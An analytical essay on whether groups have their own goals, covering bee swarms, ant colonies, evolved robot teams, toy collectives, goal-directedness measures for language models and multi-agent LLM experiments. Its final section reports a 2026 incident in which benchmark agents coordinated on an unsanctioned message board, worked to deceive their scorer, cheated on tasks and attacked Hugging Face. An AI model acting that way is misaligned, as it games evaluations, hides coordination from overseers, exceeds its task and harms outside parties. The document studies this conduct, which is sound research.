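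Some researchers train several language-model agents together. Ten of the 84 works in Zhang's collection use a shared reward. Nine of these assign credit to whole agents, and one assigns it to messages. Only one work in the collection estimates how much a single message changed the result. If a team kept its goal in the messages between its members, most of these methods could shape that goal only indirectly, by rewarding the agents that wrote and read those messages.

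For widely used commercial products, even the training objective is uncertain. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement of whether either company trains them to coordinate. Their agents may work together well because each is capable and follows instructions. In that case, there may be no group-level maximand for the team to represent.

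## What insect colonies and evolved robot teams show

There is less doubt about what shaped insect colonies and laboratory robot teams. Honeybee workers pass on their genes mainly through their queen, so natural selection has favoured workers that help the colony do well. Experimenters choose how evolved robots are scored and can inspect every connection in the winning controllers. We can therefore ask what each group represents, where, and whether the representation steers the group towards anything.

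### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In spring, a honeybee queen leaves the hive with several thousand workers. They cluster nearby for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees look for a new home. Seeley, Visscher and Passino recount in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* how the biologist Martin Lindauer discovered this search. He noticed that bees dancing on the surface of a swarm had no nectar or pollen on them, which suggested that they were not advertising food.

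The choice has five steps:

1. Scouts search the surroundings for cavities.
2. A scout that finds a promising one returns and performs a waggle dance, which indicates where it is. The better the site seems to her, the more intensely she dances, and the more scouts she attracts to it.
3. Scouts for one site butt their heads against dancers for other sites and give a short vibration, the stop signal. A dancer that receives several of these gives up her site.
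4. When enough scouts support the same site, they have reached a quorum and the choice is settled.
5. Scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up, and the swarm flies to the site.

Few of the bees know much about the options. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees in the colony never visit any site, and most of the rest visit only one.

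Biologists first knew the stop signal from foraging. A bee that has met danger at a food source gives the signal to nestmates dancing for that source. Seeley (2011) and five colleagues, in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied how scouts use it. They filmed 40 dancers on two swarms. Of these dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing about 36 seconds after the signals began. In 109 dances on three more swarms, the signals were concentrated near the end of each dance, even when the dance was long. If signals had become more common only because time passed, long dances should have attracted many of them midway. The researchers concluded that the signals end the dances, but they inferred this from timing and did not add or remove signals.

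In the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow to see which scouts signalled to which. They offered two other swarms only one box each.

| | While the swarm was choosing | After it had chosen |
|---|---|---|
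| Two boxes: signals from scouts for the other box | 213 | 185 |
| Two boxes: signals from scouts for the same box | 24 | 210 |
| Two boxes: dancers that received signals | 66% | 77% |
| One box: dancers that received signals | 26% | 86% |

While the swarm is choosing, scouts use the signal mostly on dancers for the rival site. Once it has chosen, they use the signal on all dancers alike, which helps bring the scouts back to the cluster before it leaves. Four swarms are a small sample, but the contrast between 213 and 24 is large, and the one-box swarms fit the same explanation.

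### Why the swarm does not get stuck

A standard model of the process, which *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses, tracks the proportion *x*_i of scouts committed to each site *i* and the proportion *x*_u that are uncommitted:

**d*x*_i/d*t* = γ_i*x*_u − α_i*x*_i + ρ_i*x*_u*x*_i − Σ_j β_ji*x*_j*x*_i**

The four terms stand for scouts that discover the site themselves, scouts that abandon it, scouts recruited by dancers, and scouts that give up after stop signals.

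Suppose that sites A and B are equally good and that A has slightly more support. Abandonment and recruitment change both groups by the same percentage, so they do not affect A's relative lead. Discovery adds γ*x*_u to each group, and stop signals remove β*x*_A*x*_B from each. If the losses are larger than the gains, they take a larger share of the smaller group, and A's lead grows. This happens when

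**β*x*_A*x*_B > γ*x*_u**

If A has 40 per cent of the scouts, B has 30 per cent and the discovery rate γ is 0.1, the stop-signal rate β has to be above 0.25 for A to grow relative to B. Below that, the two groups drift towards equal size.

Seeley and his colleagues found the same pattern in their own models. A swarm that faces two equal sites stays deadlocked if there are too few stop signals, but settles on one at random if there are enough. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm in the model chooses it. The swarm also deadlocks between equal sites if scouts signal to every dancer they meet, including those dancing for their own site.

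Brains seem to solve a similar problem in a similar way. Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues, in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, describe how separate populations of neurons or insects gather evidence for different options until one population reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. Marshall and colleagues proposed that scouts convert one another directly, but the later work on stop signals showed that this would leave a swarm deadlocked between equal sites if support decayed even slightly. Stop signals correspond better to the connections by which competing groups of neurons suppress each other. Passino, Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Swarm cognition in honey bees*, add other similarities, such as parallel processing and a memory spread over many places.

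The comparison with brains is good evidence that the swarm as a whole weighs its options, but much weaker evidence about what the swarm aims at, because these models take the quality of each option as given. If scouts preferred damp holes near the ground, the same dances and stop signals would lead the swarm to one.

### The swarm's beliefs and its standard

The balance of support between sites is a belief-like state of the swarm, because it tracks how good the sites are and the swarm uses it to choose between them. No single bee has this state, since a typical scout has seen only one site and cannot compare it with the others. In Shea's terms, the balance is descriptive, like a fleet's running total of deliveries.

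Once one site reaches a quorum, the state also becomes directive. The swarm is not yet at the site, and the quorum sets off the piping, warming up and flight that take it there. The chosen site is therefore a strong candidate for a collective goal. Rupert would say the scouts' own commitments explain the flight, but the group's procedure partly produced those commitments by making the supporters of other sites give up. Thousands of bees that have never seen the new home also fly to it.

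Each scout judges a cavity for herself and dances accordingly, so the standard for a good nest is in the individual scouts, each of whom has her own version. At most, it is a goal the scouts share. It may not be a goal at all, because a scout's nervous system could turn features of a cavity into longer or shorter dances without representing a future home. Nothing in the experiments suggests that any bee, or the swarm, represents the colony's fitness.

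### Ant colonies that choose more consistently than ants

Acorn ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in hollow acorns and nuts, and they move when a nest becomes unsuitable. Scouts inspect possible nests and lead nestmates to the ones they accept. Once the number of ants at a site passes a quorum, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there. Because a single ant can also choose a nest, researchers can compare a colony's choices with those of its members.

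Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether colonies judge a nest on its own merits or only by comparison with the other nests available. Suppose nest A is darker, nest B has a better entrance, and an experimenter adds a decoy that is as dark as A but has a worse entrance. The decoy should not affect the choice between A and B, but it makes many animals more likely to choose A, which now looks good by comparison. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Edwards and Pratt tested 26 colonies, and the decoys had no effect on their choices.

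In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) compared ant colonies with lone ants and found that decoys changed the preferences of the lone ants but not those of intact colonies. Single honeybees can be inconsistent too. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes how their preferences can run in a cycle, as majority votes can.

A colony can avoid such errors because its members do not need to compare options. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* explains colony choices by supposing that each ant accepts a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keeps searching. A decoy that one ant visits cannot distort the judgement of another ant that never sees it. Ants can compare nests, according to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, but the colony's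 choices do not require it.

Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, studied how workers' yes-or-no answers about nests can add up to a ranking in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. If 100 workers have thresholds for accepting a nest spread evenly from 1 to 100, a nest of quality 70 gets 70 acceptances and a nest of quality 60 gets 60. The colony therefore prefers the better nest, although 90 workers give both nests the same answer. The colony's standard then depends on the spread of thresholds across its workers, and no single worker needs to have that standard. This is closer to a collective standard than the scouts' separate judgements in a honeybee swarm.

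Some of the contrast between colonies and single ants may come from testing the ants alone. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, caution that workers did not evolve to choose a nest alone. An isolated ant may do badly because her situation is unnatural, so her errors may not show how she would behave in the colony.

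Newer results also make colonies look less than perfectly rational. One test of rationality is how long a colony takes to choose between two nearly equal options. Choosing the worse one does little harm, so a rational agent should decide quickly, whereas people tend to take longer. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that colonies avoid this error. But Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, gave ten colonies six pairs of nests that differed in one to three features, and which pair it was made no clear difference to how long the colonies took to choose. The colonies were small, with 14 to 35 workers, and the experiment did not directly repeat the earlier one.

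Chan and colleagues also had to revise their view of which nests the ants preferred. They expected colonies to prefer dark nests, tall cavities and narrow entrances. Colonies almost always took the darker nest in two of the tests, but when only height differed, they tended to prefer the shorter cavity. In one test, a colony split between two nests and did not reunite, so even a small colony does not always act as a unit.

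### Why consistency is not enough

Consistent choice is evidence of unity of purpose. If a colony's preference between A and B changed whenever someone added a decoy, no single ranking could describe its choices, and an observer would have to say that the colony wanted different things on different occasions. The colonies that ignored decoys were easier to treat as single agents than their individual ants were.

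But a sieve is also consistent. It keeps large stones and lets small ones through regardless of what else is in the pile, and nothing in the sieve represents a large stone. A colony whose workers each apply a fixed threshold might work in much the same way. Its thresholds could count as represented goals if they guide the ants' search until they find the right kind of nest, as a stored target can guide a fleet. The colony's choices alone can't show whether they do, so researchers would have to look at what the thresholds do inside the ants.

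Consistent behavior is also weak evidence of what a group's goal would be. An ant colony that reliably moves into the dark might be seeking darkness, a safe nest or the survival of its brood. In the wild these probably occur together, because light may get in through a damaged wall. In a laboratory, where the experimenter darkens a nest with a piece of wood, one can occur without the others.

### Robots that evolved to work together

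A robot's inner workings are easier to check. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved teams of ten robots, each two centimetres wide, in a 50-by-50-centimetre arena. The robots had to push tokens to a strip beside the arena's only white wall. One robot could push a small token, but a large token took at least two. The researchers evolved the robots in simulation and later transferred controllers to real ones.

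There were three tasks:

- In individual foraging, the arena held six small tokens, and each gave one point to the robot that delivered it.
- In cooperative foraging, it held four large tokens, and each gave one point to every member of the team, including those that had not helped.
- In altruistic foraging, it held six small and four large tokens with the same scoring. A robot that collected small tokens kept those points and also received its share from the large ones, so it outscored teammates that spent their time on large tokens.

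Waibel and colleagues also varied whether teams consisted of genetically identical robots or a random mix, and whether selection favoured the teams with the highest total score or the individual robots with the highest scores. For each task, they ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and each run had 100 teams and lasted 300 generations.

| Task | Best teams | Further result |
|---|---|---|
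| Individual foraging | Mixed, with individual selection | Identical teams did as well once every method tested the same number of different controllers |
| Cooperative foraging | Identical, with either kind of selection | Their best scores were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams |
| Altruistic foraging | Identical, with either kind of selection | Mixed teams with individual selection collected mostly small tokens |

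These results agree well with Gardner and Grafen's theory. Whether the researchers selected individual robots or whole teams made no significant difference to identical teams, as one would expect of clonal groups. Mixed teams under team selection resemble groups with repressed competition. They still favoured large tokens in the altruistic task, but selection improved them inefficiently because a good controller could be stuck in a bad team, and the next generation put the controllers into new combinations. The theory allows for this inefficiency.

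Waibel and colleagues also changed the scoring partway through an experiment on mixed teams with individual selection. For 300 generations, each large token gave five points to each of the two robots that delivered it, and the robots came to collect a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then gave every team member one point per large token instead. By generation 500, the robots preferred small tokens. Selection had adapted them to their individual scores, even though this left their teams scoring lower than before.

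### What the robots could represent

Each robot had five infrared sensors and two camera readings that distinguished only black from white. These fed into three hidden neurons, which controlled the speed of two wheels. The controller had 32 adjustable connections. Signals ran only from sensors to wheels, and nothing carried over from one moment to the next, so a given set of readings always produced the same wheel speeds.

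Such a robot cannot count deliveries or remember a target, so if its sensors give the same readings, it does the same thing whether its team has delivered three tokens or none. Its hidden neurons might still represent something local, such as an obstacle ahead, and a signal that turns the robot towards the white wall might be directive. But according to Waibel and colleagues, the controllers were too simple even to distinguish large tokens from small ones accurately.

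The team as a whole has slightly more information available than a single robot, because the arena can store some. When a robot is stuck behind a large token, another robot can sense it there. The first robot's position could therefore guide the second to where help is needed, without either having a memory. But that position carries information about only one token. No state in the robots or the arena is known to represent the team's total and steer the robots towards it.

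### How the three views read these cases

The robot evidence favours the view that the maximand describes only design. The team score explains why identical robots evolved to push large tokens as a team, while seven sensor readings and 32 connections explain how they do it. This view is also right that nobody has found a representation of fitness in bees or ants, or a plan of the mound in termites. But the site a bee swarm chooses is part of the mechanism that moves the swarm, and describing only the swarm's design leaves that out.

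Ant colonies have goals if a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, because someone who assumes that a colony wants a dark nest can usually predict where it will go, even after an experimenter adds a decoy. Colonies can also change how they choose. Chan and colleagues describe earlier work in which colonies relied more on a feature after it had been the only difference between nests. This looks like the adaptation that Jørgensen and colleagues require of a collective agent, although a modeller could instead describe the colony as following one fixed policy that takes its earlier moves as inputs.

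The robots do worse on the same test. Assuming that they want points works well in the original arena, but if someone painted the opposite wall white, they would probably push tokens there for no points. Their controllers are also fixed, so Proposition 16 implies that a finished team is not a collective agent if the model keeps the robots' observations separate. A larger system that includes the evolutionary process does adapt. But when Waibel and colleagues changed the scoring, that system adapted in a way that hurt the team, so even it was not pursuing the team's total.

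The view that a collective goal needs a representing state explains the swarm best, because it distinguishes things that the other views conflate. The balance of support is a group state that tracks the sites, the chosen site is a group state that steers the bees, and each scout has her own standard for judging a cavity. The colony's maximand is none of these. Selection for colony success appears to have given the swarm a collective goal, but that goal is a particular tree hole, and the swarm no longer needs the goal once it has moved in.

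## How to tell a represented goal from a tuned pattern

A rat that presses a lever for food might be acting on a represented goal or out of a habit left by training. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling these apart, which Okasha discusses. The goal criterion is that the animal acts differently once the outcome has lost its value. An experimenter can use conditioning to make the food less valuable to the rat, then give the rat the lever again. If it still presses, it is acting out of habit. The instrumental criterion is that the animal is sensitive to the causal link between action and reward. If the experimenter changes which action brings the food, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria.

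Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal may need such learning to reason "if I were to do x, I would get y", but it could act on something like a belief and a desire without reasoning that way. Under the vaguer standard he prefers, the behaviour must be too flexible and complex to explain without beliefs and desires. He doubts that anyone will find fully explicit criteria, because the link between inner representations and behaviour is too indirect. Experimenters usually have to intervene to find out whether a goal is represented.

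### Three collectives with the same score

Interventions can separate collectives too. Suppose that ten agents divide themselves between two jobs, A and B, and that the group's score depends only on *n*, the number of agents on job A:

***W* = 100 − (*n* − 7)²**

Developers have trained three collectives on this score, and all of them reach the maximum of 100.

- In P, seven particular agents always do job A and the other three always do job B.
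- Q keeps a shared record that reads "7". If the number on job A differs from the record, agents change jobs until it matches.
- R keeps a running reading of the score. It tries moving one agent at a time, keeps a move that raises the score and undoes a move that lowers it.

An experimenter now removes three of the agents on job A. Four remain, so the score drops to 91. P stays at 91 because its other three members only ever do job B. In Q, those three move to job A. R moves them one by one, and its score rises from 91 to 96, 99 and 100.

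In a separate test on full collectives of ten, the experimenter changes the scoring so that the best number on job A is 3. A collective with seven agents there now scores 100 − (7 − 3)² = 84. P and Q stay at 84, while R takes agents off job A until its score is back at 100.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three agents removed from job A | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Best number moved from 7 to 3 | 84 | 84 | 100 |

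P shows only a design-like pattern. Q has a goal, because its record serves to get seven agents onto job A and is therefore directive in Shea's sense. But that goal is a proxy for a high score. In training, having seven agents on job A always coincided with the highest score, and when the experimenter separated the two, Q kept seven agents on job A and lost the points. Only R behaves throughout like a single agent that wants a high score, so only R would pass Jørgensen and colleagues' abstraction test for that goal.

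The change of scoring can test either of Dickinson's criteria, depending on what the collective might want. If it wants points, they are worth as much as before, but a different action now earns them. If it wants seven agents on job A because of the points, that outcome has lost its value. Q keeps acting as it did before, like the rat with its habit. But nothing inside Q links having seven agents on job A to the score, so for Q that outcome has lost no value.

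The removal test also shows whether "7" stood for seven agents on job A or three on job B, which are the same arrangement in a group of ten. A collective that aimed at three on job B would have left its last three members where they were and scored 91, like P.

Still, refilling job A does not prove that Q stores a target. Suppose another collective has seven seats at job A, and its agents take any empty seat they find. It would behave exactly like Q in both tests without keeping a record. To tell them apart, the experimenter can change Q's record to "5". Q then moves two agents off job A and earns 96 under the original scoring. The collective with the seats would keep seven agents on job A until someone added or removed a seat.

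An edit can also help show whether a goal belongs to the collective or is just one that each agent has. Changing the number in the shared record redirects all of Q. If each agent kept its own copy instead, changing one copy would directly alter only what that agent tried to do.

### Whether R has a goal or follows a signal

R does best in the tests, but it stores no target. Its reading is descriptive because it only tracks the current score. If the experimenter changed the reading from 100 to 50, R might keep one bad move, such as putting eight agents on job A, but fresh readings would soon bring it back to seven. Q would stay wherever the edit sent it. To redirect R permanently, the experimenter would have to change its rule for comparing scores. For example, if the new rule made R keep the moves that lowered the score, R would drive the score down.

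That rule is the best candidate for a goal in R. Its role is to raise scores, training kept it because it did so, and Shea does not require a goal to include a stored target or a way of detecting success. The rule "yield to the heavier vehicle" also raised a fleet's score in training, but unlike R's rule, it does not use information about the score itself.

So it is reasonable to credit R with a goal, but a thin one. Suppose the scoring stayed the same, except that having exactly one agent on job A earned 150. R would stay at seven, because any one move from there lowers the score. A collective that represented the higher score and knew how to get it would accept a temporarily lower score to reach it.

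R also pursues a high reading rather than a high true score. If a faulty sensor added four points for every agent on job A, R would settle with nine agents on that job, where the reading is 132 and the true score is 96.

R suggests a further problem with Dickinson's instrumental criterion. Dickinson took meeting it to require a representation of how the outcome depends on the action, but R adjusts to a new link between action and outcome by trial and error, without ever representing the link. R does worse on the goal criterion, because a rat can stop wanting a food, whereas only rewriting R's rule would stop R from responding to its reading.

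### Measures of goal-directedness

Two published measures of goal-directedness can also take a whole collective as the agent, although their creators tried them on single agents. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random guessing does. Ten agents can divide themselves between two jobs in 1,024 ways, and 120 of these put seven agents on job A. If we treat the whole division as one decision, the goal of a high score narrows the prediction from 1,024 options to 120:

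**ln 1,024 − ln 120 = 2.14**

The measure cannot distinguish P, Q and R until someone intervenes, because until then all three get the same 2.14 (leaving aside R's brief trial moves). It also counts avoiding a high score as much as seeking one. A collective with nobody on job A would get 6.93, because only one division of labour has the lowest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign for results worse than random would fix this.

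They also prove a theorem that helps explain why proxy goals are hard to rule out. If a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for goals about that variable as for goals about the outcome. The agents here affect the score only through how many of them are on job A, so as long as the scoring stays fixed, that number will explain any collective's behaviour at least as well as the score does.

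Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the capabilities it has:

**(actual score − random score) / (best score within its capabilities − random score)**

If each of the ten agents picks a job by tossing a coin, the average score is 93.5, whether the best number is 7 or 3. After the scoring changes, R gets 1, while P and Q each get (84 − 93.5) / (100 − 93.5) = −1.46, which is worse than random. This calculation assumes that all three could have reached 100. If P's agents cannot do each other's jobs, or if Q has no access to the score, their results show a lack of ability and are weak evidence of what they pursue.

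Everitt and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing the parts of a task separately. They asked language models current in early 2025 to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did less than it could have. In a group, a similar shortfall could come from members making little effort or coordinating badly, and we couldn't tell which from the shortfall alone.

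The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given a model competing goals, such as keeping its answers short.

### Reading one agent's inner states

Researchers can't look up a record marked "7" inside a language model, so they train decoders to read its internal states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, so it did not have to explore.

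Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance, so it was not simply favouring one corner. A test with keys was closer to Dickinson's goal criterion. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

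They then trained a small network to predict what each square contained from the model's inner states. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and its best guess for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Many mistakes may therefore have been sensible steps towards a goal whose position was slightly wrong in the model's inner states. But in nearly every condition the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the decoder missed some of the information that guided them. The fit improved when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, though this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

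The decoded map is only descriptive, but the model's plans are closer to a directive state. Another decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from inner states recorded after the model finished reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time from states recorded before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

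Arghal and colleagues also tried the kind of edit that would redirect Q. They replaced some of the model's inner states with states from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the states in a single layer, at the places where the decoder had read the map, did not change the moves. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but only at the text of the grid or just before the model answered, which is close to showing the model a different grid or giving it a different answer. The study therefore found states that carry information about the goal, but did not establish whether those states steer the model.

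### Coordination among ten language-model agents

In groups of language-model agents, researchers can look for coordination that no single member accounts for. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a guessing game played by groups of ten agents. Each agent named a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or see one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

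Agents that all search in the same way usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 217. If everyone guesses 21, the total is 210, and if everyone guesses 22, it is 220. The group can succeed only if some members guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition received only the rules and advice on how to search. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the characters and added instructions to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

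He looked for synergy, which is information that several sources give together and none gives alone. Suppose a light is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Neither switch alone helps you to guess whether the light is on, but the two together settle it. One of Riedl's tests for synergy was

***S* = *I*(*V*_t; *V*_t+1) − Σ_k *I*(*X*_k,t; *V*_t+1)**

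Here *V* is the group's error, *X*_k is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the members' guesses do, even when their separate contributions are added up. A second test checked for synergy between pairs of agents, and a third measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error.

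| | Plain | Persona | Told to think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* above zero | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* < 0.001 |

Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group can produce synergy, but that only the agents told to think about others act as an integrated unit aimed at the target. Even in those groups, a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. He takes this to mean that each agent was aligning with the shared feedback. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success alone, but the two together did. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three kinds of group.

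Some of the evidence is fragile. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the test for *S* at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. In a stricter version of the test on pairs, Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents that each search alone. Only the groups told to think about others passed (*p* = 0.025), and the same groups clearly failed a closely related version (*p* = 0.99). Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data.

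The experiment cannot show that a group has a goal of its own. Riedl told every agent in its prompt that its goal was to help the group reach the mystery number, so if the agents represented that goal, they shared a goal that Riedl had given them. In the third prompt, Riedl also explicitly asked for complementary guesses. Nobody had trained these groups on their joint result, so they had no maximand from this game to represent.

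Synergy is also the wrong kind of evidence for a represented goal. Riedl notes that it arises in very simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion. It can also be absent when there is a goal. While nobody disturbs Q, the number of agents on job A never changes, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and *S* is zero. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, add that perfectly synchronized or cloned parts can supply only redundant information. A group of copies that pursued one goal in lockstep would therefore show no synergy.

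Riedl and Rosas also say that the theory leaves open what counts as the parts, the outcome or the timescale, and they separate detecting synergy from identifying its causes. To look for causes, a researcher could apply the tests for P, Q and R to Riedl's game, training groups on the joint result with no goal in any prompt and letting them keep notes between rounds. The researcher could then remove three agents, secretly reward a different total, or change a number in the notes, and see which total the group moves towards.

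## The agents that attacked Hugging Face, and whose goal they pursued

In July 2026 a far larger group of language-model agents began keeping shared notes, which nobody had planned. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone.

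The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

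ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the specified way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from using it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer instead. METR understands that OpenAI did not check the transcripts in this way, so the agents could have passed at once.

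### How the agents organized themselves

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted the first message on July 8, asking for help with its impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning a new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], arrived with the same task and a much larger budget for working on it. The first agent gave it a dossier of findings, and PHASEONE[big] began dividing up the work of fooling the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work originating with PHASEONE[big].

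Some agents owned a project, some recruited volunteers for it, and others ran the experiments. They marked messages with words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a particular shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed it. When B came back, it thanked D.

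Coordination also failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work.

Many newcomers reacted to the board with great excitement, read what was there and joined an existing line of work without much thought about whether it would help their own task. METR noticed little free-riding, such as an agent getting others to work on its task without helping them in return.

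### Why they joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to fool the scorer. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify the reasons they gave for joining, with more than one allowed per agent.

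| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the primary motive listed for about 60 of the 100 in the analysis. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The agents could already produce the flags, which fits METR's reading better. But the two motives were often hard to separate, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

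On either reading, the agents had departed from their assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI had told them to use one particular weakness, but they tried to get a passing score by other means.

### What is known about their training

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI says it trained the research model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other capabilities. A researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Neither statement establishes whether collaborating agents ever received a joint score. METR's investigation did not cover training, and OpenAI redacted some of what METR had written about it.

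The agents also had some unplanned practice. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another, at first to ask for files they could not find. OpenAI says the research model's training overlapped with this period.

Agents could have learned to use such a board from being scored individually, but individual scores do not easily explain why they helped each other. Suppose one agent asks for a missing file and another supplies it. If training scores each agent on its own task, the first agent's success makes it more likely to ask again, but the second gains nothing from answering, so its reward does not reinforce answering. Either the planned training in collaboration rewarded helpfulness, or the agents learned it elsewhere, perhaps from the human writing used to train language models.

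Even a team reward would probably have applied to teams that OpenAI set up for training, not to 1,200 agents with different tasks that met by accident. In the July evaluation, each agent expected a score for its own task. Nearly all the agents were copies of one another, so the population resembled a clonal group. But Gardner and Grafen's theorems describe selection acting on many groups, and nobody is known to have compared whole populations of this kind and kept the ones that did best.

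The incident is therefore a case of coordination without a known group-level maximand. It cannot confirm that a maximand gives a group its own goals, and if these agents had no collective goal, that would not count against the idea either. On the view that a maximand describes only design, the design to explain here is a single model's.

### One agent or many

On Dennett's view, the population had a goal of its own if treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour well. On the morning of July 11, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share of agents taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20 per cent to over 90. A single agent that wanted to understand the scorer might well have shifted its effort this way, but so might hundreds of separate agents that each hoped to pass their own task, because a general method of cheating would have helped them all.

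The two descriptions imply different behavior when an agent has to give something up. Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them, and others produced results only after that agent had finished. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told agents that had already seen the flag that they had no score left to lose. A single agent in charge of 1,200 runs would likewise use up its least valuable runs first. Many agents volunteered, though an agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to.

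The volunteers still weighed their own chances. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared an ambitious version of it, then judged the risk to its own task too high and removed it minutes before submitting. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, worried that taking part "forfeits our chance". It agreed after others pressed it and it had decided its own chances were close to zero.

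If each agent wants to pass and also cares somewhat about helping the others, we would expect both the volunteering and the bargaining. Describing them all as one agent would not predict the bargaining, because a single agent would not have to persuade its own parts to go along with an experiment.

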